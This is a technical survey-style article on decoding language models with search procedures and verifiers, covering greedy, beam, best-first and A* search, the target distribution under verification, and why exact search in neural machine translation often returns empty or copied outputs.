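# Searching a language model's outputs with a verifier: guarantees, failures and evaluation

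## Language models, search procedures and verifiers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible text, usually as a continuation of some prompt. The text may be a translation, computer code, a mathematical proof or anything else that can be written as a string of symbols. Each run of the model produces one of a vast number of possible outputs, and some of the others may well be better. Many systems therefore add a search procedure, which looks through possible outputs, and a verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores what the search finds. The base model is the language model whose outputs the search looks through, used without further training.

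### How a model builds an output

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. In one pass, the network takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again, until it picks a special end-of-sequence token. An unfinished output is called a prefix.

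The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

p(output) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each token's conditional probability is at most 1, so adding a token can never raise the probability of the sequence. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all complete outputs that begin with it, so each extension keeps only a share of that total. For a neural model the share is always less than the whole, because such a model never gives any token a probability of exactly 1, as Stahlberg and Byrne point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019).

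If each of a hundred tokens has probability 0.9, the whole output has a probability of about 0.00003. A long output can therefore be excellent and still very improbable, and ranking outputs by total probability favours short ones. Once a search has found a complete output with probability 0.2, it can drop every prefix whose probability is below 0.2, because adding tokens can't raise it. Some such shortcut is essential. Stahlberg and Byrne calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

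### Search procedures on a small tree

Lipkin and colleagues give an example small enough to search by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, `a` and `b`, and every output is two tokens long. The model's first token is `a` 90 percent of the time, and its second token nearly always differs from the first. The verifier accepts outputs that end in `a`.

| Output | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
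| aa | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | accept |
| ab | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | reject |
| ba | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | accept |
| bb | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | reject |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it returns ab, which is the mode, the most probable complete output. But greedy decoding can miss the mode. If the model started with a only 60 percent of the time and then produced a or b with equal probability, greedy decoding would still start with a and return an output of probability 0.3, while ba would have probability 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396.

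Sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so on average ab comes out 891 times in a thousand and bb once. Many systems first adjust these probabilities with a temperature setting. A temperature near 0 makes sampling behave like greedy decoding, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and high temperatures make all tokens closer to equally likely.

Beam search extends several prefixes at each step and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. At width 2 it keeps a and b, extends them to all four outputs, then keeps ab and ba. At width 1 it is greedy decoding. The compute it uses is easy to control, but it can't recover a prefix it has dropped, so it may miss the mode at any practical width.

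Best-first search always extends the most probable unfinished output found so far, whatever its length. On the tree, it extends a (0.9) and finds ab (0.891). The only other prefix, b, has probability 0.1, and extending it cannot raise that probability, so the search can stop with ab as the mode. *Best-First Beam Search* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) presents beam search and best-first search as one algorithm with different settings. Both keep a queue of prefixes. Beam search extends the shortest first and caps how many it extends at each length, while best-first search extends the most probable first and has no cap. Removing the cap guarantees that the search finds the mode, but it can also make the search impractical, because the number of prefixes to extend grows exponentially with output length in the worst case.

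Greedy decoding, beam search and best-first search do not use the verifier, and on the tree all three return ab, which the verifier rejects. Rejection sampling draws complete outputs until the verifier accepts one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drawing strings until one is valid JSON. On the tree, the chance that a draw is accepted is 0.009 + 0.099 = 0.108, so rejection sampling needs about nine draws on average. It never stops if the model gives accepted outputs zero probability. Best-of-N draws a fixed number of complete outputs, N, and returns the one that the verifier scores highest. Ten draws from the tree include an accepted output 68 percent of the time. Otherwise, best-of-N returns a rejected output, and a caller who does not check the score will not notice.

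### Exact and learned verifiers

An exact verifier checks a precisely stated property and is never wrong about that property. A learned verifier is a trained model that estimates whether an output is good. Some verifiers can evaluate only complete outputs, while a prefix verifier can evaluate unfinished ones.

Unit tests run a finished program on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are exact but need a whole output. A proof checker such as Lean, which tests a formal proof against the rules of logic, is also exact. A parser, which tests text against a grammar, can be exact on prefixes too. It can accept a prefix with an open bracket, because the bracket can still be closed, and reject one with an unmatched closing bracket, because no continuation can fix it. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines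 an exact prefix verifier as one that accepts a prefix if and only if some continuation leads to an accepted output. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) assumes a fast routine that makes this check for every possible next token at once.

The usual learned verifier is a reward model, which developers train on examples of good and bad outputs. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) divides reward models into outcome models, which score a finished solution, and process models, which score the reasoning step by step. *OPV* (2025) aims to fix a known flaw in outcome checks, which pass a solution with the right final answer even if its steps are faulty, as when two errors cancel.

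One project may need several kinds of verifier. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string match for one question set, a symbolic checker for mathematics, test cases for code, and, for other question sets, a small language model that answers yes or no.

An exact verifier can still give the wrong verdict for the user's purpose. In an example from V and colleagues, a rule may reject "120 minutes" when the reference answer is "2 hours". Language models handle such variation better. When *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested verifiers on 168 answers, the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference verdict on all but eight (95.24 percent). But models used as judges can be inconsistent and influenced by how plausible an answer looks, while hand-written checks often cover too little. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes this trade-off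 and tries a middle way, using data to derive small sets of executable checks.

### Three goals that look alike

A user may want any accepted output, the most probable accepted output, or a sample from the target distribution. On the tree, either aa or ba will do for a user who wants any accepted output, and ba is the most probable. The target distribution is the base model's distribution conditioned on acceptance, which means dropping the rejected outputs and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Sampling from it gives ba with probability 0.099 / 0.108, or 11/12, and aa with probability 1/12. If the verifier gives a reward instead of a verdict, a common choice is to multiply each output's probability by exp(reward / β) before rescaling. A small β gives the reward more weight, and a large β keeps the distribution close to the base model's.

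The right goal depends on how much the verifier leaves out. Botta and colleagues note that someone who needs a proof or a working program needs only one good output. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, consider translating Spanish into formal English. A verifier for formality would accept any formal sentence, even one unrelated to the Spanish. Only the model's probabilities tie the output to the original, so the search should preserve them.

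A procedure can always return an accepted output and still sample from the wrong distribution. Suppose a sampler draws one token at a time and redraws whenever an exact prefix verifier rejects. On the tree, the verifier accepts *a* as the first token because *aa* is still possible. The sampler therefore chooses *a* first 90 percent of the time and must then choose *a* again. It never reaches a dead end, but it returns *aa* nine times in ten. Under the target distribution, the probability of *aa* is only 1 in 12. The distortion is much milder in an example from Botta and colleagues, where the model writes random bits and the verifier requires at least one 0. The same sampler produces the string of all 1s with a final 0 twice as often as each other accepted string, even though all accepted strings are equally likely under the target distribution.

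Botta and colleagues also describe finding any accepted output as easier than sampling from the target distribution. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) prove how hard it is, in general, to find the mode (the most probable output) and to condition a model. They take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and build a model that first writes m random bits, one for each variable. If the bits make the formula true, the output ends there, with probability 1/2^m. Otherwise the model adds one more random token, which halves the probability. The mode therefore gives a solution whenever the formula has one. This makes finding the mode NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

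With the same model, conditioning becomes a counting problem. The probability that the output ends right after the m bits is the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing it gives the number of solutions. This is #P-hard, the counting counterpart of NP-hard, even though the only constraint is that the output have a given length. It would be easy in a simple Markov model, where the next token depends on a bounded summary of the past, but a language model's next token can depend on everything before it.

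These worst-case results come from models constructed to be hard to search, and they do not rule out finding the exact mode of a real model. Stahlberg and Byrne, for example, found the exact mode of a translation model for all 2,169 sentences in a test set.

### The value of a prefix

Sampling from the target distribution from left to right requires, for each possible next token, the probability that the base model will end with an accepted output if it continues from there. This probability is the value of the prefix ending in that token, written V(prefix). Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define value more generally as the expected verdict when the base model completes the prefix. For rewards, the weight exp(reward / β) replaces the verdict. On the tree, V(a) = 0.01 and V(b) = 0.99. Before any token is generated, the value is the overall chance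 of acceptance, V(start) = 0.108.

The correct next-token probability follows from Bayes' rule, as Yang and Klein show. Starting from a prefix, the chance that the model writes a certain token and then goes on to an accepted output is p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token). Dividing by the chance of acceptance from that prefix gives the probability of the token among accepted outputs alone:

p(token | prefix, accepted) = p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

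For the first token of the tree, this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.108 = 0.083 for a and 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.108 = 0.917 for b. Conditioning on acceptance changes the model's odds from 9 to 1 in favor of a to 11 to 1 in favor of b.

The new probabilities add up to one because V(prefix) is the average of V(prefix + token) over the next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) states this recursion for general targets. When the new probabilities are multiplied along a whole output, each V in a numerator cancels against the same V in the next denominator, leaving p(output) × verdict / V(start). This is the target distribution, so the formula is correct, and sampling with it doesn't require discarding any complete outputs.

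The value differs from two simpler quantities that are easily mistaken for it. The first is the output of an exact prefix verifier, which reports only whether V is above zero and so is the same for a and b. The second is the reward of the best completion, which Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish from the value and which is also the same for both. A prefix with one acceptable ending in a million looks fine by either measure, but its value shows that the base model will almost never find that ending.

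Computing an exact value requires summing over every possible completion, which is usually infeasible, so most methods train a model to estimate the value, as Yang and Klein did.

### Where failures come from

A bad result can come from the search, the model's probabilities or the verifier. Translation researchers have long distinguished the first two. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of that field, calls it a search error when the search does not find the highest-scoring translation, and a model error when the model gives a worse translation the higher probability.

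The tree can produce a search error even when nothing is wrong with the model or the verifier. If greedy decoding chooses among the tokens that an exact prefix verifier allows, it first takes *a*, the more probable token, and then has to take *a* again. It returns *aa*, which has probability 0.009, although *ba* is also valid and eleven times as probable. Finding a valid output that is more probable than the one returned is enough to prove a search error.

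Showing that a model's probabilities do not track quality requires a judgement from outside the model. Stahlberg and Byrne found that, for more than half of their test sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search had mostly hidden this by failing to find the most probable translation. The most probable output can be useless even when the model is accurate. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is a poor choice for anyone who wants to see a typical sequence.

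The third possibility is a false positive, an output that the verifier accepts although it is not what the user wanted. If the base model favours a false positive, that one output can make up most of the accepted samples. Suppose the verifier on the tree wrongly accepted ab and made no other mistake. About 89 percent of accepted samples would then be ab, and best-first search would return it immediately. More search would not help, because the verifier would still accept ab; only a stricter check can reveal the error. Formal guarantees do not remove this problem. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues write in *BEAVER* (2025), no general procedure can decide whether code is secure, so every evaluation has to use a checkable substitute, and any proof applies only to that substitute.

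A learned verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how often it will accept wrong outputs found by search. Researchers usually report average performance, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) warns that an average can hide systematic failures, such as the known tendency of language-model judges to favour an answer because of its position, because of its length or because they wrote it. The paper therefore requires that a model used as a checker have a bounded chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the other side uses. Search can exploit a verifier's weaknesses in a similar way, even when nobody intends it to. If a judge favours long answers, best-of-N will pick out the long ones, and a larger N gives it more of them to pick from.

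## Exact and beam search in machine translation

Neural translation systems of the late 2010s used the model's own probability as the score, with no separate verifier, so the best translation was by definition the most probable one (the mode). Between 2017 and 2019, researchers found that a more thorough search gave worse translations, contrary to what this scoring implied, and that exact search often returned an empty translation.

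### Wider beams, worse translations

Before neural networks, translation programs pieced sentences together from stored phrases, and a wider beam usually improved the result. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tested whether a wider beam also improved neural translation, using the University of Edinburgh's 2016 systems on eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short.

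In almost every language pair, translation quality peaked at some beam width and then fell as the beam widened further. The peak came at width 4 for Czech to English and at around 30 for English to Romanian. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named this effect the beam search curse in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*. The loss is severe at extreme widths. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020), BLEU on 1,000 test sentences was 36.42 at width 5, 36.30 at width 10, 32.83 at width 100 and 14.66 at width 500.

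### Exact search and the empty translation

Even a beam of 500 covers only a tiny part of the search tree, so these experiments could not show what an exact search would return. Stahlberg and Byrne answered that question for one English–German model by running an exact search.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
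| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Exact search found the model's most probable output (the mode), as guaranteed, but that output was useless as a translation. Beam search produced usable translations because it so often missed the mode. Widening the beam barely changed how often this happened. Search with width 100 took ten times as long as with width 10 and still missed the mode for 53.6 percent of sentences.

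The mode was also empty for 47.7 percent of sentences with a recurrent network and 41.2 percent with a convolutional one. A larger and better transformer reduced the share to 25.8 percent. Long sentences were affected most, and the original model's mode was nearly always empty for those above 40 tokens.

### Length bias

The simplest explanation is that total probability favours short outputs. Yang and colleagues traced how a wider beam makes this worse in a Chinese–English system. A finished translation can enter the beam only if the end-of-sentence token ranks among the best few continuations, which happens earlier with a wider beam. The search therefore finds more short candidates and selects the shortest because they have the highest probability. Phrase-based systems also favoured short outputs, but they had to cover the whole source sentence before stopping, whereas a neural model can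 stop at any step.

With a beam width of 5, this system's translations were 87 percent as long as the references. At that ratio, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by e^(1 − 1/0.87), or 0.86, so the system lost 14 percent of its score because of length alone. The lower score doesn't only reflect how BLEU is calculated, because a translation that is much too short must have left something out.

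The best evidence for this explanation comes from another experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne, in which exact search returned the most probable translation of a fixed length. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0. When they used the length of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9, so the most probable translation of the right length was a good one. However, this search was slower, and they could run it on only 48.3 percent of the test set. Those sentences were easier than average, since beam search scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set.

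### Copies of the source sentence

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found a different kind of bad output, copies of the source sentence. In two standard training sets, between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of the "translations" were mostly copies of the source, left there by careless collection of web text. An English–French model trained on such data produced copies for 2.6 percent of sentences at beam width 1, 2.9 percent at width 5, 3.2 percent at width 10 and 3.5 percent at width 20.

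The model's token probabilities explain why a wide beam is more likely than a narrow one to return a copy of the source sentence. The first word of a copy is improbable, because few training examples begin that way, so a narrow beam drops it. A wide beam keeps it. After about three copied tokens, the model assigns almost all its probability to further copying, so the copy loses almost no probability from then on, while real translations lose some with every word.

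Ott and colleagues tested the cause directly by replacing some of the translations in clean English–German data with copies of the source sentences. With 1 percent copies, BLEU at beam width 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10 percent, BLEU more than halved at every width except 1.

Copying of the source sentence seems to be one of several causes of the beam search curse. Ott and colleagues attribute much of the loss at wide beams to these copies. Yang and colleagues object that such copies appear only in European-language datasets, while their Chinese–English system had the curse too. The copy rates are also modest, and by a rough calculation, a rise from 2.6 to 3.5 percent would lower a BLEU score of 41 by less than half a point.

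### An unrepresentative mode

Length bias and copy noise are faults in the model or its training data. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, instead blame the decision to search for the mode (called "MAP decoding"). If a model spreads its probability over a huge number of translations, the most probable one is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. For the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, where training data were scarce, the 1,000 samples together covered less than 1 percent of the model's probability on average. The beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than one in ten of these sentences, and for just under half of the German ones. Across all the test sets, the empty output appeared among the samples for at most a third of sentences, and when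 it did, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

The samples also matched human translations well in length and word frequencies, while beam search outputs were usually too short. A model whose samples have the right length hasn't learned to write translations that are too short, even if its most probable output is empty.

The model's probabilities may still be part of the problem. On the news test sets, a single sample between German and English was far worse than the beam search output, scoring 23.6 against 37.1 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. Ott and colleagues found direct evidence that a model can spread its probability too thinly. For English–French, the expected BLEU was 44.5 when they scored one human translation against another, but 28.6 for two samples from their model. Spreading probability over too many outputs lowers the probability of each good translation,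 which makes it easier for a copy or an empty output to be the most probable.

### Narrow beams as a helpful bias

Meister and colleagues propose that narrow beams work so well because they favour outputs that spread surprisal evenly across tokens. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the surprisals of an output's tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the output's total probability. According to a hypothesis from cognitive science, speakers also prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly. An empty translation instead takes one very surprising step, ending at once, and so avoids the many small surprisals of a full sentence. A narrow beam rules out such outputs because it discards very surprising tokens as soon as they appear.

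They make this precise by changing what the search maximises:

score(output) = log p(output) − λ × Σ (surprisal of the token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

When λ is zero, the best output is the model's most probable one. As λ grows without limit, the best output becomes that of greedy decoding, and a version of the penalty for sets of outputs likewise gives beam search. At intermediate values of λ, exact search with this penalty came close to the BLEU of the best beam search. Penalties of this kind also prevented most of the drop in BLEU at large beam widths. At width 500, ordinary beam search scored 14.66, while the best combination of penalties scored 36.35.

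The experiment shows that evenness helps, but it shows less clearly that evenness is why narrow beams succeed. Simple length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the length, scored 35.11 at the same width. Most of the improvement can therefore be achieved by correcting for length, without a theory of human preference.

### How a perfect model can have a useless mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that bad modes would appear even if the model had learned its data perfectly. Suppose that 1 percent of the training outputs for some sentence are empty, and the other 99 percent are spread evenly over 10,000 good translations. Each good translation then has a probability of 0.000099, while the empty output has a probability of 0.01, about 100 times higher. A perfect model would reproduce these probabilities, so its mode would be empty even though 99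 percent of its samples would be good.

More generally, suppose a share ε of the data is spread evenly over M bad outputs and the rest evenly over N good ones. A bad output is the mode when ε / M > (1 − ε) / N, or equivalently when ε > M / (M + N). With 10 bad outputs and 20 good translations of a short sentence, more than a third of the data would have to be bad. With the same 10 bad outputs and a scientific abstract that could be translated in 2^100 ways, a share of about 8 in 10^30 is enough. Rare noise can produce the mode if it takes few forms, such as an empty output or an exact copy of the source, because good translations divide their probability among many wordings.

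Varied noise has the opposite effect. If every word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake, a sample contains ten mistakes on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. Yet the mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any misspelling.

If this argument is right, longer inputs should have empty modes more often, because the number of good outputs grows quickly with length. Yoshida and colleagues confirmed this with exact search on a Chinese–English translation model. The probability of an empty output fell as the source sentence got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of any single good translation. Overall, 57.7 percent of the modes were empty.

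They also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model from 2023, using 1,000 written instructions as prompts. The model's most probable output was empty for 70.7 percent of them. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer, which is consistent with the argument. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned on complete replies to instructions, the rates were 16 and 7.7 percent, respectively.

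A degenerate mode is therefore not proof of a bad model, though Yoshida and colleagues say plainly that real models have errors.

### Rejecting degenerate outputs

If a few bad outputs are each more probable than any good one, a verifier that rejects them should make a good output the mode, because conditioning on acceptance leaves the remaining outputs in the same order. In the example above, rejecting the empty output is enough, since it leaves 10,000 good translations. But if another 0.5 percent of the data were copies of the source, the copy would become the new mode, about 50 times likelier than any good translation. The verifier has to reject every bad output that is more probable than the most probable good one.

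A simple rule can catch some faults, such as copying the source, but not others. Ott and colleagues tried a "no copy" rule that discards any finished translation sharing at least half its words with the source. It recovered much of the translation quality lost at wide beams, because it catches partial copies as well as exact ones. Cleaning the training data also helped, and combining the two worked best.

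Short outputs are harder to remove because they vary in length, so a minimum length excludes only some of them. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than 0.25 times the source length, exact search tended to return translations that were still short, between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length.

Yoshida and colleagues therefore fixed the exact length instead of setting a minimum. The table gives their results for a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, with the log-probabilities converted to odds.

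| Length in tokens | Most probable output | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any (the mode) | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | Four people were killed. | 1 in 17,500 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. | 1 in 41,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

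If only empty outputs were ruled out, "Four people died" would still rank above the much fuller translation in the last row. With the length fixed at 12 tokens, the full translation is the most probable output. For other sentences, and for a small GPT-2 model that wrote stories, the most probable output was also nearly always fluent and relevant once the length was sufficient. However, the search took too much computation to go beyond 12 tokens, which is shorter than most real translations.

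Nobody can tell in advance how many bad outputs a verifier must catch. Because probabilities add up to at most one, fewer than 15,000 outputs can be more likely than an output with a probability of 1 in 15,000. But the probability of a page of text may have dozens of zeros after the decimal point, which makes this limit too large to be useful.

The modes of LLaMA-7B and its variants had several faults. LLaMA's non-empty modes often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a piece of it, and Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts. Fixing the length would not stop a model from repeating its prompt. Yoshida and colleagues did not run exact fixed-length search on these models. For LLaMA-7B they used an approximate method, a beam search guided by a learned value estimate. They trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether a reward model would rate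 the finished answer as good, and added the logarithm of its prediction to the prefix's score.

On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided output 55 percent of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5 percent. The degenerate outputs seen in exact search did not appear. But the classifier rewarded good answers in general, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of removing degenerate outputs from the benefit of a better score.

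### Length normalisation

Many translation systems dealt with short outputs by dividing the log-probability by the output's length. In Koehn and Knowles's tests, this improved the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved peak quality to beam widths between 30 and 50 in almost all cases. Quality still fell at larger widths.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on the normalised score, again on the easier part of their test set. The outputs were about the right length, and normalisation raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search at width 10 still did slightly better, with 37.0. Normalisation also doesn't help with outputs that are bad but long enough, such as copies.

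A more direct correction is to predict how long the translation should be. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the source sentence and penalised translations that fell short of the prediction. At beam widths around 15, this method scored 35.84, against 34.07 for plain length normalisation. At widths around 40, it scored 36.22. For this system at least, wider search became slightly helpful instead of harmful once the scoring function was improved.

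### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding gives up the search for the mode. It draws a set of samples, compares each with all the others using a measure of similarity, and returns the one with the highest average:

chosen output = the sample h with the largest average of similarity(h, y) over all samples y

Suppose 30 samples consist of one empty output and 29 different wordings of a translation. Each appears once, so they can't be ranked by frequency. But the empty output shares no words with the rest and scores close to zero, while a wording that shares many phrases with the others scores well. If the similarity measure gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the ideal version of this rule would return the mode, so searching for the mode treats every translation but one as equally wrong.

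Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 samples and METEOR as the similarity measure. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, where the models were least certain, it scored 26.0 on average, against 24.3 for beam search. On the German test sets it scored lower than beam search, 34.4 against 37.1.

*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found no equivalent of the beam search curse in minimum Bayes risk decoding, as quality kept rising when the number of samples was increased to 100. When about 10 percent of the training data consisted of copies, beam search copied the source for around half of the sentences, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so for under 10 percent.

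That protection depends on bad outputs being rare among the samples. Copies of the same sentence have a similarity of 1 to one another. If good translations had an average similarity of 0.4 to one another and 0 to the copies, a copy would be selected once copies made up about 29 percent of the samples.

Müller and Sennrich conclude that the method has the length bias of whatever similarity measure it uses. In German–French translation, where references averaged 20.2 tokens, translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a measure that penalises extra material and 20.9 with one that penalises omissions. On test sentences similar to the training data, the method did not generally beat beam search.

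### Tests on newer language models

The experiments on the beam search curse used translation models that are now obsolete. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2, a general language model fine-tuned to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem may no longer apply. Beam search at width 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The scores were closer on COMET, a learned measure that is more sensitive to meaning, at 83.9 and 83.5. However, good results from a narrow beam do not show that the model's mode, its most probable output, is good. The original LLaMA's mode was empty for some inputs.

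Recent accounts of text generation treat it as established that a model's most probable output can be poor. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) links this weakness to the flat, repetitive text that greedy decoding and beam search tend to produce. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, but recommends it less for dialogue or stories.

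Wider search by the model's own probability has also failed to improve accuracy on reasoning tasks. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Its beam search extended answers one reasoning step at a time and ranked them by perplexity, which already corrects for length because it is based on the average log-probability per token. Going from a single sample to width 4 left Qwen2.5's accuracy unchanged and lowered Mistral's by 3.9 points and Llama 3.1's by 5.4. The Llama figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 3.4 points at width 4.

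Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise in the score. Perplexity is a weak indicator of whether a step is correct, and the more candidates the search compares, the more likely a wrong one is to score best by chance. A beam width of 4 improved all three models when a trained step-by-step verifier replaced perplexity.

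## Best-first search that bounds how often a model breaks a rule

Exact search did little for translation because the most probable output was often bad. With a verifier, the same search can find the most probable output that passes a check and put firm bounds on how often the model's outputs pass. Developers want these bounds because a model that usually follows a rule may still sometimes leak a private address or write insecure code, and a few test runs can miss these failures.

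### Why best-first search is exact

In this example, a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model stops with probability 0.55 or writes C with probability 0.45. After B, it stops with probability 0.9 or writes D with probability 0.1. The verifier accepts "A stop" and rejects "B stop".

At each step, best-first search takes the most probable item from its queue. If the item is unfinished, the search runs the network once (a forward pass) and adds the item's one-token extensions to the queue. If the item is complete, the verifier checks it.

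| Step | Taken from the queue | Result | Forward passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start (1.00) | adds A (0.60) and B (0.40) | 1 |
| 2 | A (0.60) | adds A stop (0.33) and A C (0.27) | 2 |
| 3 | B (0.40) | adds B stop (0.36) and B D (0.04) | 3 |
| 4 | B stop (0.36) | reject | 3 |
| 5 | A stop (0.33) | accept | 3 |

Only "A C" (0.27) and "B D" (0.04) remain in the queue. Adding tokens to a sequence can't raise its probability, so no output that begins with either of them can have a probability above 0.33. "A stop" is therefore the most probable accepted output.

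The argument works for any model and any verifier. When the search removes its first accepted output from the queue, everything still in the queue, and anything that could be extended from it, is at most as probable. The search has already removed any more probable complete output, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier never has to judge a prefix. Without a verifier, the first complete output removed is the mode. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, identify this procedure as Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find the shortest route through a network. Surprisal serves as the distance because it adds up along a path and is never negative.

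Exact search can take a lot of computation. If the most probable accepted output has probability q, the search must extend every prefix more probable than q. There are fewer than 1/q such prefixes at any one length, but 1/q can be enormous for a long output.

The computation exact search needs therefore depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. Forster and colleagues studied models that inflect words, for example turning the German *Bruder* into its plural *Brüder*. This task usually has one right answer, and the mode (the most probable output) held most of the probability. Exact search finished quickly, and greedy decoding missed the mode in only 0.8 percent of cases. In German–English translation, where a sentence has many good renderings, greedy decoding missed the mode in 63.1 percent of cases, and beam search at width 100 missed it in 44.3 percent.

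### The guarantees of beam search, best-first beam search and A*

In *Best-First Beam Search*, Meister and colleagues also describe procedures between beam search and best-first search. These procedures keep beam search's cap but extend prefixes in a different order.

| Procedure | Takes first | Cap at each length | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | the shortest prefix | yes | may miss the mode |
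| Best-first beam search | the most probable prefix | yes | returns the same outputs as beam search |
| A* beam search | the most promising prefix | yes | may miss the mode and may differ from beam search |
| Best-first search | the most probable prefix | no | finds the mode |
| A* search | the most promising prefix | no | finds the mode if its estimates are never too low |

Best-first beam search returns the same answer as beam search, but faster. Suppose the beam width is 5 and the search has already extended five prefixes of ten tokens. Any shorter prefix still in the queue is less probable than all five, so the search can discard it, because its extensions could not have entered the beam. The search can also stop at the first complete output it takes from the queue. On the small tree with width 1, it extends A, discards B and returns "A stop", as beam search does, so both miss the mode,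 "B stop".

On a German–English test set, Meister and colleagues counted 93 model calls per sentence for best-first search at width 5, compared with 115 for ordinary beam search. At width 500, the counts were 1,168 and 9,770, but the BLEU score fell from 35.6 to 7.9, so the largest saving came where the translations were worst. Best-first search also needs more memory, because it may have to keep prefixes of many lengths at once.

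A* search ranks a prefix by its probability so far multiplied by an estimate of the probability of its best continuation, which may be too high but never too low. On the small tree, a perfect estimate would score A at 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and B at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A* would therefore extend B first and reach "B stop" after two forward passes instead of three.

Good estimates are hard to obtain. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, by Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023), tests a beam search that finds the best possible continuation over the next few tokens. With a beam width of 5, looking three tokens ahead took 103 seconds per sentence, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary beam search.

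A* loses its guarantee when the beam width is capped, because an estimate that is too high for one prefix can push a better prefix out of the beam. The result can also improve by accident. With the perfect estimate and width 1, A* beam search returns "B stop", which beam search misses.

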